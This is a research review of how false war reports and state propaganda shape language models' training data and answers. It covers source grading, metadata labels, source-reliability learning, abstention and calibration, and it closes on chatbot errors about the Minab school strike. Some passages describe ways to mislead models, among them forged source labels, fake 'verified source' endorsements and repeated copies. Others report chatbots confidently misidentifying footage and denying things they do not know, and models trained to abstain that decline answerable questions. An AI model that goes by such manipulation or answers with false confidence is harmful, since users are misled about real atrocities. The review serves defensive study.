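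*Knowledge-Based Trust* mostly dealt with settled facts, and its estimates were more accurate when the researchers started from Freebase, a large database of known facts. No such database exists for events as recent as last night's fighting. If most sites repeat the same false report, the algorithm can rate the report as true and then raise the ratings of the sites that published it. Detecting copies would reduce this risk, but the researchers considered doing so across billions of sources an unsolved problem.

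A site can also be reliable on one subject and not on another. A state news agency might earn a high rating from thousands of correct football results, and its false report about a battle would then benefit from that rating. Estimating reliability separately for each subject is one way to address this. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026) compares language models with older algorithms, including one that takes this approach, on structured data such as facts about films.

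Developers don't seem to have applied truth discovery to pretraining yet. The closest recent use is in live search. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) turned claims into yes-or-no questions, collected the top 20 results from Google News and used a language model to compare the sources' answers. Comparing 20 results is far easier than comparing every page in a crawl, so a developer could start by comparing sources on the few hundred most disputed events before each update.

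### Who grades the sources

Any method that weights sources needs somebody to decide how reliable they are, or at least which facts to check them against. The grades can matter more than the arithmetic. This table shows the probability that the town fell under different grades, with the same 1,000 pages each time:

| Ministry's reliability | Each observer's reliability | Five independent denials | Five repeats of one denial |
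|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.15% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 16% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9% | 69% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 54% | 86% |

A developer who trusted the ministry and doubted the observers would conclude that the town had probably fallen, while someone with the opposite sympathies could be almost certain that it hadn't.

Existing ratings are open to dispute too. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025) sorts news sites mainly by the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news outlets. Few people outside Russia would dispute putting Reuters in the reliable group and RT in the unreliable one. But the Guardian is in the "mixed" group with Fox News and the New York Post, so a developer who halved the weight of every mixed site would halve the weight of the Guardian's war reporting.

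Language models are not obviously better judges. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a source's popularity affected the answers of 13 models more than its reliability did, although both effects were small. When Kondrup and colleagues asked a model to rate websites without live search, it declined to rate 20 to 40 percent of them, mostly because it had too little information about the site.

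Still, a developer cannot avoid the problem by refusing to grade sources. Without grades or grouping, the ministry supplies 96 percent of the text because more sites copied it. The developer could at least publish the grades and the evidence for them, so that others can challenge them. Each grade should also apply to a particular kind of claim, because a ministry that is reliable about the name of its new commander may not be reliable about the towns he has captured.

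Ratings also tend to favour large outlets in rich countries. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) tests language models against NewsGuard's ratings of 2,302 outlets, all in English and based in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. A model could do well on this test without having any information about a local newspaper in eastern Ukraine. By default, *CrediBench* excludes sites with very few links, and a new site run by people in a besieged town may have hardly any.

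A developer could reduce this bias by treating an unrated source as unknown rather than unreliable, as the Admiralty code does. But if every unknown source counts as a new witness, a propagandist can invent five observers to support a false claim, and if unknown sources count for nothing, the data may lose the only eyewitness accounts of an attack. An investigator can avoid both problems by checking the content of each video or statement, but no pipeline can do that for a whole crawl.

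State media is a harder problem in languages with little free press. In Uyghur, for example, removing it would leave a model with much less text, and keeping it would teach the model the Chinese government's account of events. A compromise would be to keep pages on ordinary subjects, so the model can learn the language, and give less weight to pages on contested events. The model could then learn about those events from independent reporting in other languages.

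Developers who want to give trusted outlets more weight may also have too few of those outlets' articles. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked which of 3,668 news sites block OpenAI's training crawler. Among sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates high for factual reporting, 55.4 percent blocked it, compared with 3.7 percent of those rated low. The share of FineWeb's text that came from sites rated high fell from 0.46 percent in a 2020 release to 0.26 percent in a 2025 release.

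Repeating the remaining articles helps only partly, because models learn little more from a text after a handful of repetitions. Buying access works better. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that Le Monde and the Washington Post, among others, allow OpenAI's crawlers but block those of other companies. Makers of open models usually can't afford such deals, and DFRLab considers them most at risk.

### Removing evidence along with propaganda

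Software that filters war videos by their content can remove valuable evidence, as happened with YouTube's videos from Syria. In 2017 YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist videos. VOX-Pol's *Vital Human Rights Evidence in Syria is Disappearing from YouTube* quotes YouTube's announcement that over 75 percent of the videos it had removed for violent extremism in the past month were taken down before any person flagged them. But the system also removed videos from groups that were recording war crimes or collecting extremist propaganda as evidence.

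About 180 Syria-related channels closed within a few months, according to The New Arab. The Syrian Archive, which preserves such footage, worked with YouTube to restore about 20 channels with some 400,000 videos, while another 150,000 videos remained in doubt. YouTube admitted in CNN's *YouTube and Syria* (2017) that it sometimes makes "the wrong call".

It isn't clear how much disappeared in total. In a video that Columbia Journalism Review describes, the archive's co-founder Hadi Al Khatib says that YouTube removed more than 200,000 videos of the Syrian government's bombings. SpaceWar, a military news site, later reported that the archive had helped restore more than 650,000 videos, a fraction of those deleted. Such footage can be important evidence. EFF's *Documentation of War Crimes Disappeared by Automated Tools* notes that the International Criminal Court used videos the archive had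 found when it prepared an arrest warrant over crimes in Libya.

Jeff Deutch, a researcher at the archive, told the Taipei Times (2020) that AI often cannot grasp the historical, political or linguistic setting of a post. An extremist group's video and an activist's copy of it show the same footage and differ only in who posted them and why. A filter for training data would have the same difficulty with a page that reproduces Russian propaganda to expose it. Information about origin could have protected the Syrian channels if YouTube had known which groups ran them. But a rule against small, unknown accounts would also have removed them.

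Wrongly filtering a page out of training data does less damage in one respect than wrongly taking down a video, because the developer discards only its own copy and the page stays online for courts and historians. But the mistake is harder to discover, because nobody tells a website's owner that a developer has filtered out its pages, whereas the Syrian activists could see that their videos were gone and could appeal. To find such mistakes, developers could keep what they remove and have people who know the region and language check a sample of it.

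Some researchers doubt that removing low-quality text helps large models. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with some of the filters. But once the models were large enough and had trained for long enough, the unfiltered sample gave the best results. For a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers estimate that reaching that point would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs to date.

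They mainly measured how well the models predicted text, which is weak evidence of whether the models would repeat false reports. They also make an exception for false text that looks like good text. For example, they expect that a model would learn the wrong capital of France from enough pages that named Copenhagen, though they consider such text rare. In a small check on four academic subjects, including astronomy and medical genetics, pages that supported the correct answer to an exam question outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one. But those pages predated 2023 and covered settled knowledge, and in the first days of a war the ratio could be reversed.

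Removing the Pravda articles from Common Crawl would reduce a model's training text by almost nothing. Mohri and colleagues' results are a better argument against broad quality filters than against removing known propaganda.

### Stories that move, and propaganda a model never sees

Removing a propaganda site doesn't remove its stories from other sites. For this reason, the list of known sites in the test by Tonneau and colleagues missed most of the relevant pages. Grouping pages by the origin of their claims could catch more, because a ministry's video has the same origin whether it appears on a newspaper's site or a Pravda site. But this works only if the newspaper names its source or leaves some other trace of it. The grouping also has to be done claim by claim, since one article may contain a paragraph from the ministry and another from the paper's own reporter.

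Removing propaganda too thoroughly from training data might leave a model unable to recognise it. If a developer removed every page about the supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model would have no particular reason to reject the story when it appeared in a user's message or a search result. Mohri and colleagues cite research suggesting that some toxic text in pretraining makes toxic behaviour easier to remove later. Something similar may be true of false news, but false reports are often harder to recognise by their wording than toxic language is.

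Fact-checks can teach a model about a false story without presenting it as fact. In one of the chatbot studies, models rejected fabrications more often when a fact-checker had debunked them. A developer could remove most of the 960 pages that copy the ministry's video but keep the original statement, the observers' reports and any fact-checks. The model could then learn what the ministry claimed and why others denied it. No one seems to have tested whether this would also make the model more cautious about the ministry's next claim.

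## Training models to take account of the source

A developer could keep doubtful pages instead of deleting them, and show the model where each one came from. The model could then learn that the Russian defence ministry announced the capture of a town without learning that the town fell. Filters would remove less evidence, and if the model could learn on its own which sites to trust, nobody would have to grade millions of them.

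The change to training is small. The developer puts a label, such as the site's address, in front of each document, and training then reduces

−log p(next token | label, all the tokens before it)

for the words of the document only.

Labels alone would not solve the problem, though. Suppose 80 percent of the pages about an airstrike come from sites that blame one side, and the rest from sites that blame the other. With labels, a model can learn that each group of sites has its own account. But people usually ask a chatbot a question without naming a website, and a model that has only learned to predict each site would then average over them:

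p(claim | no label) = Σ p(site) × p(claim | site).

The answer returns to 80 percent, the same as it would be without the labels. The developer could add a trusted label to every question. Otherwise, the model would have to learn more from sources with a good record than from other sources.

### Learning a source's record

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) showed in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that this can happen. Meta-learning is learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because nobody designed the training method to produce it.

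The researchers took 4,000 famous people and replaced their names with random strings, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". They wrote six questions about each person, on matters such as occupation, nationality and date of birth. They also wrote definitions, which said whose name a string stood for. Each definition began with a tag that represented its source. The tags were random strings too, so the model had no earlier reason to prefer one. The model was Pythia, with 2.8 billion parameters, and the experiment had three steps:

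1. In stage one, the model trained on definitions and on questions with their answers. Definitions with the reliable tag always fitted the answers. If xyz was Cleopatra, the answers described a queen. Definitions with the unreliable tag never fitted. One might say that "abc" was Socrates, while the answers about abc described somebody who had lived in Britain.
2. In stage two, the model trained on definitions of new people, some with each tag. This time every definition was correct, and there were no questions, so nothing in the training rewarded the model for treating the tags differently.
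3. The researchers then asked about the new people.

The model gave better answers about people whose definitions had carried the reliable tag. It had learned to predict both sets of definitions equally well, but it used the set tagged reliable more when answering. The difference in answers was small but statistically significant over 20 runs.

The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected this, because a model needs information about Socrates to detect that he does not fit the answers. They also found the effect in three other families of language models. A weak version appeared in a tiny model they trained from scratch on number puzzles, so the effect does not depend on what a model learned in pretraining.

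The researchers have a partial explanation. Each training document pushes the model's parameters in some direction. After stage one, the push from a definition was closer in direction to the push from correct answers about that person when the definition had the reliable tag than when it had the unreliable one. Learning a definition with the reliable tag therefore improved the answers too. It is unclear why ordinary training leads to this difference.

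One result seems to conflict with the idea that the model had learned which sources to trust. In stage two, the researchers included a third tag that the model had never seen. When they asked directly whose name a string stood for, the model did better on definitions with the new tag than on those with the reliable one. They could not explain this. If news worked the same way, propagandists would do best to keep moving to new web addresses. But when the researchers merged the two stages into one, the model did better on definitions with the reliable tag. Pretraining is closer to the single-stage setup because it mixes familiar and unfamiliar sites throughout.

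The definitions also had to end with the person's name for the effect to appear, and real news follows no such pattern.

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) ran a related test that more closely resembles conflicting news reports. They trained GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained unsourced descriptions that agreed with one outlet or the other. The researchers then asked the model about the remaining 20, for which it had seen only the two conflicting descriptions.

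| How often TechNews was right about the first 40 | How often the model gave TechNews's version of the other 20 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

This effect is much larger than the one in Pythia, probably in part because the model had to choose between two versions. When outlets disagreed, the model almost always chose the version from an outlet that was right three times in four. That is the best policy when only one answer is allowed, but it means the model also learned nearly all of that outlet's errors. Berglund and colleagues also tried a harder version, in which the model had to behave like the chatbot in the more reliable description, but early results were inconclusive.

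Both experiments used small artificial datasets in which a source's record was easy to see, so ordinary training may not have the same result. Citing well-known institutions did not make the false claims in *Believe It or Not* any easier to teach, although the model must have already read a lot about those institutions. So a good reputation in earlier training does not seem to be enough. A consistent label on every document might work better, since the model would not have to find the source in the text.

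### Addresses in front of documents

Developers can use a page's web address to label its source, because crawlers record the address of every page they copy. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested how such a label affects how much a model remembers. They trained models on invented biographies and measured how many bits of fact each model stored. A birthday counted for more bits than a gender because there are more possible birthdays. A model trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter.

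They then mixed the biographies with junk text, which made up seven-eighths of the training data. The model still met each useful fact 100 times, but its capacity for useful facts fell to a twentieth. When they put the same special token in front of every useful document, without telling the model that it meant quality, capacity recovered to half the original level. For a model with 7 billion parameters, these ratios would mean a capacity of 7 billion bits without junk, 350 million with junk, and 3.5 billion with junk and the token.

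Labels were less necessary for frequent facts, because junk reduced the model's capacity by only a factor of 1.3 when each useful fact appeared 1,000 times in training. A label should therefore matter most for events that few pages mention, such as a strike on a small town.

As Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out, however, the "useful" documents in this experiment were those about people who came up often, regardless of whether the documents were true. A false story that a hundred Pravda sites repeat would be useful in this sense, and a marker on those sites might help the model remember it.

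Several teams have since tried labels on real web text. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the site's name in front of each document for the first 90 percent of training and left it out for the rest, so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well on ten standard tests as an ordinary one trained on 240 billion. Replacing each site's name with a random code worked equally well, so the model evidently benefited from information about which documents came from the same site, even when the name was unrecognisable.

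In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained a model with full page addresses and matched the test results of 100 billion tokens of ordinary training with only 60 billion. After the full 100 billion tokens, the model's average score was only slightly higher than the ordinary model's, at 47.8 percent compared with 46.7, and the advantage nearly disappeared when the questions came without worked examples. Labels for topic or for a rough grade of quality did not help, nor did the method of Gao and colleagues on this data.

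*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that quality labels had merely been too coarse. A finer quality score also let a model trained on 60 billion tokens match one trained on 100 billion without it, although giving the model both the score and the address was no better in the end than giving it one. The researchers also noticed that the end of an address often summarises the page, which makes the following words easier to guess. Some of the faster learning may therefore have little to do with who published the text.

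*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large model trained with labels in front of every text, giving its type of content, language, subject and source.

These studies measure how efficiently models learn and how much knowledge they acquire, but not whether labels make a model less likely to learn a false report as fact. The closest test uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. *KoCo* (Li, Cai and Shen, 2026) labelled each document by its type of source, its kind of content and how long it would stay valid, from "ephemeral" to "evergreen". The resulting model scored 36.6 percent on TruthfulQA without a label and 40.4 percent with a suitable label before the questions. A model trained with site addresses did not improve in the same way.

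That is encouraging, but the researchers picked the label to suit the test, and web pages debunking common misconceptions have existed for years. Their source labels are also so broad that the BBC and a propaganda site posing as a newspaper could both count as "Media".

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, came closer to the problem of conflicting accounts. They trained models from scratch on news articles, with or without labels giving the outlet's address, country and continent. They then asked questions whose answers differ between countries, such as which agency publishes the census, and told every model the country. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, shifted towards the right answer for both countries in 24.1 percent of pairs when trained with labels and 21.4 percent when trained without them. Most of the ability therefore came from having the country at test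 time, and training with labels added a little. But each answer in a pair was true in its own country, so the test did not require the models to discount any source.

### When texts in the prompt disagree

Researchers know more about how models treat sources when answering from conflicting texts. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster and colleagues found that repetition could reverse a model's preference for governments over individuals as sources. They also tested what kind of repetition matters.

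The researchers gave each model two tables about an invented person, building or event, which differed in one detail. They measured how much the sources changed the answer by comparing probabilities:

preference = p(answer A | tables with sources) − p(answer A | tables without sources).

The researchers then tested one government agency against social media accounts in three ways. When two accounts each supplied a copy of the same table, the models' preference shifted toward the accounts by 34 percentage points on average, and the models preferred the accounts to the agency. When one account's table appeared twice, with no second source, the shift was still 30 points. But when two accounts were named above a single copy of the table, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still preferred the agency.

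A historian would do nearly the opposite. Langlois and Seignobos would have ignored the second copy but considered the second witness. Telling the models to weigh credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually too little to restore the original ranking.

Schuster and colleagues therefore trained the habit out of Gemma 3, a small model with 4 billion parameters. They kept a frozen copy of the model as a teacher and adjusted a second copy, the student, on 1,500 conflicts. Training reduced

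0.2 × D(without repetition) + 0.8 × D(with repetition),

where D measures how far the student's answer probabilities are from those the teacher gave when no table was repeated. The student thus learned to answer as if the extra copy were absent, while keeping the teacher's preferences otherwise.

Combined with an instruction to consider the sources, this training cut the effect of repetition by 79.2 percent when a government agency conflicted with text that had no source. The model kept 72.5 percent of its original preference for the agency. The conflicts used for training involved only newspapers and private individuals, so what the model learned carried over to kinds of source it had not been trained on.

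A developer could use this method now for answers based on live search. But it would not correct the model's preferences among sources, because the student inherits them from the teacher. A model that ranks governments above individuals would favour the Russian defence ministry's account over that of a Dobropillya resident. The researchers also repeated tables exactly, whereas real copies of a story are usually reworded. And they changed how a model processes a prompt, which may not affect how it learns from crawled web pages.

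Models have more trouble weighing real outlets than invented government agencies. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, which found that popularity outweighs reliability, also tested models by telling them to rate an outlet before using its claim. Their ratings agreed moderately well with experts' ratings (a correlation of 0.41), and the amount they then changed their answers correlated only moderately with their own ratings (0.46). So the models partly misjudged the outlets and partly failed to act on their judgments. Newer and larger models were better at telling whether a claim would bring them closer to the truth, but no better at weighing sources.

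### How a bad source could earn trust

A model can check a source's record only against the rest of its training text. In the example of the disputed town, 960 of 1,000 pages repeated the ministry's claim, so the ministry's statement agrees with 959 other pages and an observer's denial agrees with 39. The ministry is therefore the reliable source by the standard in the experiment with tags. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or misunderstandings could make a bad source look consistent with the facts.

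False claims sometimes conflict with what people write later. If Ukrainian troops are still fighting inside a town three weeks after its supposed capture, reports of the fighting will count against the source that announced the capture. But a government can keep its later reports consistent with the false claim, and Krestnikov's models did not favor the truth over a consistent falsehood.

The method is more likely to work when most of the text is accurate on most subjects. A site that denied the Bucha massacre, for example, would get a poor record. If the same site then reported the death of the invented pilot Jepp Hansen, the model might learn less from the story even if no page contradicted it. No experiment has tested this with news.

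Correct football results could inflate an outlet's record here too. Suppose a state news agency publishes 950 of them and 50 reports about a war, 10 of which are true, so that it is right 96 percent of the time. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested almost this level of reliability, with each tag breaking its usual pattern in 5 percent of cases. The model then learned wrong definitions with the good tag better than correct definitions with the bad tag. The football results could therefore make a model more likely to learn the 40 false war reports as fact.

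A model might avoid this by learning how reliable each source is on each subject, since the text shows whether an article is about football. That would be an advantage over a fixed score for each site, because outlets are rarely rated by subject. But in the experiment with tags, reliability never depended on the subject, so it is unclear whether models would learn to distinguish between subjects.

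Labels can also be forged, though less easily in training than in live search. A publisher cannot easily fake the address that a crawler records, but it can write "Source: Reuters" at the top of a page, so developers need labels in a form that ordinary web text cannot contain. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi put their labels between two special tokens. A propagandist could still choose a respectable-sounding address. Gao and colleagues improved their model's results on general knowledge by using factquizmaster.com, an address they had made up.

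Even a genuine label may name the publisher of a claim instead of its origin. The Times of India's article about the fake video of Tel Aviv, for example, would carry the newspaper's label. Labeling the origin would be more useful, but the developer would first have to trace it, which is expensive.

Anyone can make up a credential in a prompt. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a "verified source" endorsed a false answer, seven of eight models abandoned between 45 and 88 percent of the answers they had previously got right. Warning a model that a source is inaccurate does not reliably stop it from following that source. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved towards a predictor's answer even when the prompt indicated that the predictor was right 0 percent of the time.

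Models also differ widely in how they respond to what a prompt says about a source's reliability. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a measure of how often Gemma adopted a source's wrong answer rose from 1.3 to 58.6 percent when the prompt described the source as 90 percent reliable instead of 20 percent. Qwen3-32B adopted wrong answers at similar rates in both cases. Gemma's response is more sensible if the description is true, but it also makes Gemma easier to mislead with a false description.

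### An experiment on conflicting war reports

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, lists the choice between conflicting sources as an open question. It recommends varying a source's date and independence while keeping the possible answers the same, and counting how often a model switches when it should not. This advice is about texts in a prompt, but it also suits an experiment on training.

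The researchers could invent a war between two invented countries, with invented outlets to cover it, so that nothing in a model's earlier training data would favour either side. For perhaps 1,000 events, such as the capture of a town, later documents would establish what happened. One outlet would report 90 percent of these events correctly, while another would report 30 percent correctly but get every sports result right. For a further 200 events, the outlets would contradict each other and no later document would settle which was right. The researchers would mix these documents into billions of tokens of ordinary text.

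As in *MAPLE*, they would train identical models on identical documents and change only the labels. One model would see no labels, one would see the true labels, and one would see the same labels shuffled at random among the documents. They would then ask about the 200 unsettled events in new wording and without naming an outlet. If T is the share of these events for which a model gives the true account, then

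benefit of knowing the source = T(true labels) − T(shuffled labels).

The model with shuffled labels serves as a control, because adding any label could change how a model learns. The test also needs enough events that the unreliable outlet reports correctly. A model that rejected all of those reports would have learned to ignore the outlet, which a blocklist can do more simply.

The most important thing to vary is the amount of false text. The unreliable outlet's account could fill 10, 50 or 90 percent of the pages, at first only for the unsettled events and then for the 1,000 others as well. Labels might help when false accounts dominate only the unsettled events, but not when they dominate everywhere. This seems the most likely outcome, given how the model with tags learned its sources' records. Labels could then protect data voids as long as most text elsewhere was accurate, and developers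 would still have to limit propaganda to ensure that it was. If labels helped even when false accounts dominated everywhere, much of the case for removing propaganda would disappear. If they helped in neither case, removal would be the safer choice.

A second round could test forgery by putting the good outlet's label on some of the bad outlet's pages, or by moving the bad outlet to a new address halfway through. Changing the address would also show whether the odd result for the unseen tag matters outside a toy dataset.

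A university group could afford a first version of this experiment. Mukherjee and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on about 42 billion tokens each. But implicit meta-learning only became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew stronger in larger models, so a failure in models this small would be weak evidence about commercial ones. The group would need to train models of several sizes and see whether the benefit increased with size.

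## Teaching models to express doubt about recent events

Blocklists miss false stories on ordinary news sites, and nobody has tested source labels on conflicting war reports. Some false reports will therefore get into training data whatever a developer does. Some researchers accept this and want models to express doubt about things they are in no position to know. For this, the developer needs to know only when the training data ends and that accounts of the last few weeks before that date are the least settled, not which reports are false.

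Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give another reason not to rely on clean data. They argue that large text collections inevitably contain errors and half-truths, and that a base model would make mistakes even if trained on error-free text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other things it has learned. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the researchers expect a base model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The death toll of a strike that few outlets covered is just as arbitrary. But a model can avoid such errors by answering "I don't know".

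### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models discourage them from saying "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. On such a test, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers who train models to score well on these tests therefore train them to guess.

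The researchers propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right can then expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.) The expected score is then 4p − 3:

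| Chance of being right | Expected score with the penalty | Expected score without it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 0 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate, a property researchers call calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70 percent of the days for which she forecast a 70 percent chance of rain. Calibration doesn't require much skill, since a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is calibrated in a place where it rains on 30 percent of days.

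Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models, because a model reduces its training loss by matching how often things occur in its training text. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after later training. But pretraining tends to calibrate a model to its text, and the analysis by Kalai and colleagues assumes that the text is true. If most reports about an airstrike are false, a model calibrated to them will usually be wrong about the strike.

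The scoring rule also depends on having correct answers to score against. If a developer takes them from first-day headlines about an event like the explosion at Al-Ahli Arab Hospital, the rule could reward a model for repeating an early mistake and penalise it for giving the corrected account.

### Does confidence track the truth?

Some models are badly calibrated even on ordinary questions. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found that the confidence of a small commercial model that runs on users' own devices stayed near 100 percent almost regardless of whether it was right. Given 110 questions with false premises, such as the existence of something made up, the model invented an answer 69.1 percent of the time, a rate 42.7 percentage points higher than a comparable Gemma model's.

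Doubting an answer is also different from doubting the question. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used real questions from a Reddit forum, about a quarter of which rested on a false assumption. The models answered those as fluently as the others. When asked outright whether a question was sound, Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions an average score of 0.93 and unsound ones 0.84. The distinction matters for loaded questions such as NewsGuard's about Zelensky and Truth Social.

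A model sometimes answers a question despite internal signs of doubt. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) describes a case in which Ministral 3B, a small model, read a passage about a Scottish election where many of Labour's key figures lost their seats. The model was then asked whose key figures had returned to parliament. Components inside it signalled strongly that it should abstain, but its overall output slightly favoured answering. Better training could use such a signal, if there is one.

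Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times. Xu, Zhao and colleagues found 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly 30 times out of 30 (*Illusions of Confidence?*, January 2026). When they added misleading material to the prompt, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100 to 33.8 percent.

They looked for a better measure in what the model knows about related facts. Someone who knows which mathematician was vice-president of a society in 2012 probably also knows something about his career. For each main question, they wrote about eight questions on neighbouring facts and calculated

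score = p(main answer right) × [p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ]^(1/m),

where p₁ to pₘ are the shares of correct answers to the m neighbouring questions. Suppose a model always gets the main question right, but gets four neighbouring ones right 100, 100, 50 and 25 percent of the time. Its score is 0.59, although repeating the main question alone would give 1.

This neighbourhood consistency helped predict which answers would survive. Under pressure from other agents, the Qwen3 model's accuracy fell by 17.6 points even on the questions with the highest scores, and by 28.8 points on those with the lowest. However, Xu and colleagues left out facts that change over time, and their score counts how many neighbouring answers are right. For a new and disputed event, there may be no list of right answers to compare them with.

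### Questions about things newer than the model

A model can also wrongly conclude that something doesn't exist because it has no information about it. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, tested this with the video game Minecraft because its makers keep adding to it. They gave 27 models access to the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025 and asked 1,000 questions, 300 of them about features that appear only on later pages. One question was how much protection copper horse armour gives. Gemma 4 correctly replied that the pages didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B stated that the item didn't exist and therefore gave no protection, and suggested golden armour instead.

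Thakur and colleagues call this premise denial and don't count it as admitting ignorance. Models admitted that they lacked the information for only 17.1 percent of the 300 questions without the wiki, and for 56.4 percent when given five passages from it. Letting them request up to two more rounds of search lowered the figure to 46.4 percent and barely improved their answers to the other 700 questions. The extra passages on related subjects seem to have led some models to answer from those subjects.

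Newer and larger models were no better at this. Of the 13 models whose reasoning the researchers could switch on and off, 8 did worse with it on, at least without the wiki, and reasoning often turned an admission of ignorance into a denial. The models' instructions didn't mention that the game might have changed since their training, and a reminder might have helped. But the same error about a war would be serious, because a model trained before a massacre could tell a user that there was no massacre.

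So far, training models to abstain has also made them decline many questions that they could have answered. One version of a small Qwen model trained to abstain admitted ignorance on 89.3 percent of the unanswerable Minecraft questions, up from 35.7 percent, but it attempted only 43.6 percent of the answerable ones. Tests of abstention also rarely cover recent events. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), which describes a model that learned to reply with the exact words "I don't know", uses AbstentionBench. In that benchmark, 13 groups of questions leave out necessary information and only one covers answers that have changed since training.

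Chatbots with live search do much better on questions about the news. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC reports between 9 and 22 February. Four scored over 90 percent, and the best scored 95.6 percent. Most of the errors with search came from failing to find the right page. Without search, models correctly answered 51 to 61 percent of the questions from the US and Canada service, compared with the 20 percent expected from random guessing. Informed guesses about very recent news are therefore often correct, which makes it harder to justify a rule that a model should never answer questions about events after its training cutoff.

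The researchers then changed one detail in each question to make it assume something false, and added the option "insufficient information". Four chatbots that had scored 88 to 96 percent on questions without false assumptions scored between 19 percent (GPT-5) and 70 percent (Grok 4). Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected 78 percent of the false assumptions but chose the right option only 46 percent of the time. This test used only 100 questions per chatbot, and all of these models now have successors.

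Fact-checkers see the same problem with pictures. From February 2026, the British organisation Full Fact (2026) asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models neutral questions about claims it was checking, just before publishing its articles. It found 39 major errors in five months. ChatGPT, for example, misidentified a video of a fire in Glasgow as footage of a fire on a named street in Tel Aviv, supposedly posted by an Israeli outlet on a particular day in October 2024. Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so the error rate can't be calculated.

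Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website debunked the same claims when Google retested them. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used a developer interface and given the model links to posts instead of the pictures themselves. These are fair objections to treating the results as typical, but they don't excuse the answer about Glasgow. A model that can't see a video should say so instead of supplying a street name.

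### The school in Minab

One event shows why more doubt alone wouldn't be enough. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. He cites a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review said some staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school.

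Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describes how some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated. The photograph was genuine, and researchers confirmed the location with satellite images and other visual evidence. But according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493*, Gemini and Grok had attributed it to disasters in Turkey or Indonesia.

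Another picture, of people leaning over body bags, circulated as the children's funeral. The British MP Zarah Sultana was among those who shared it. Siwei Lyu, an expert in digital forensics, told Full Fact that it was AI-generated. Several shrouds carried identical portraits, and some faces further back were featureless smears. The account that posted the earliest copy Full Fact found said it had shared the picture "symbolically to reflect the scale of the tragedy". When Full Fact asked the chatbots about the picture, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro both said it was real.

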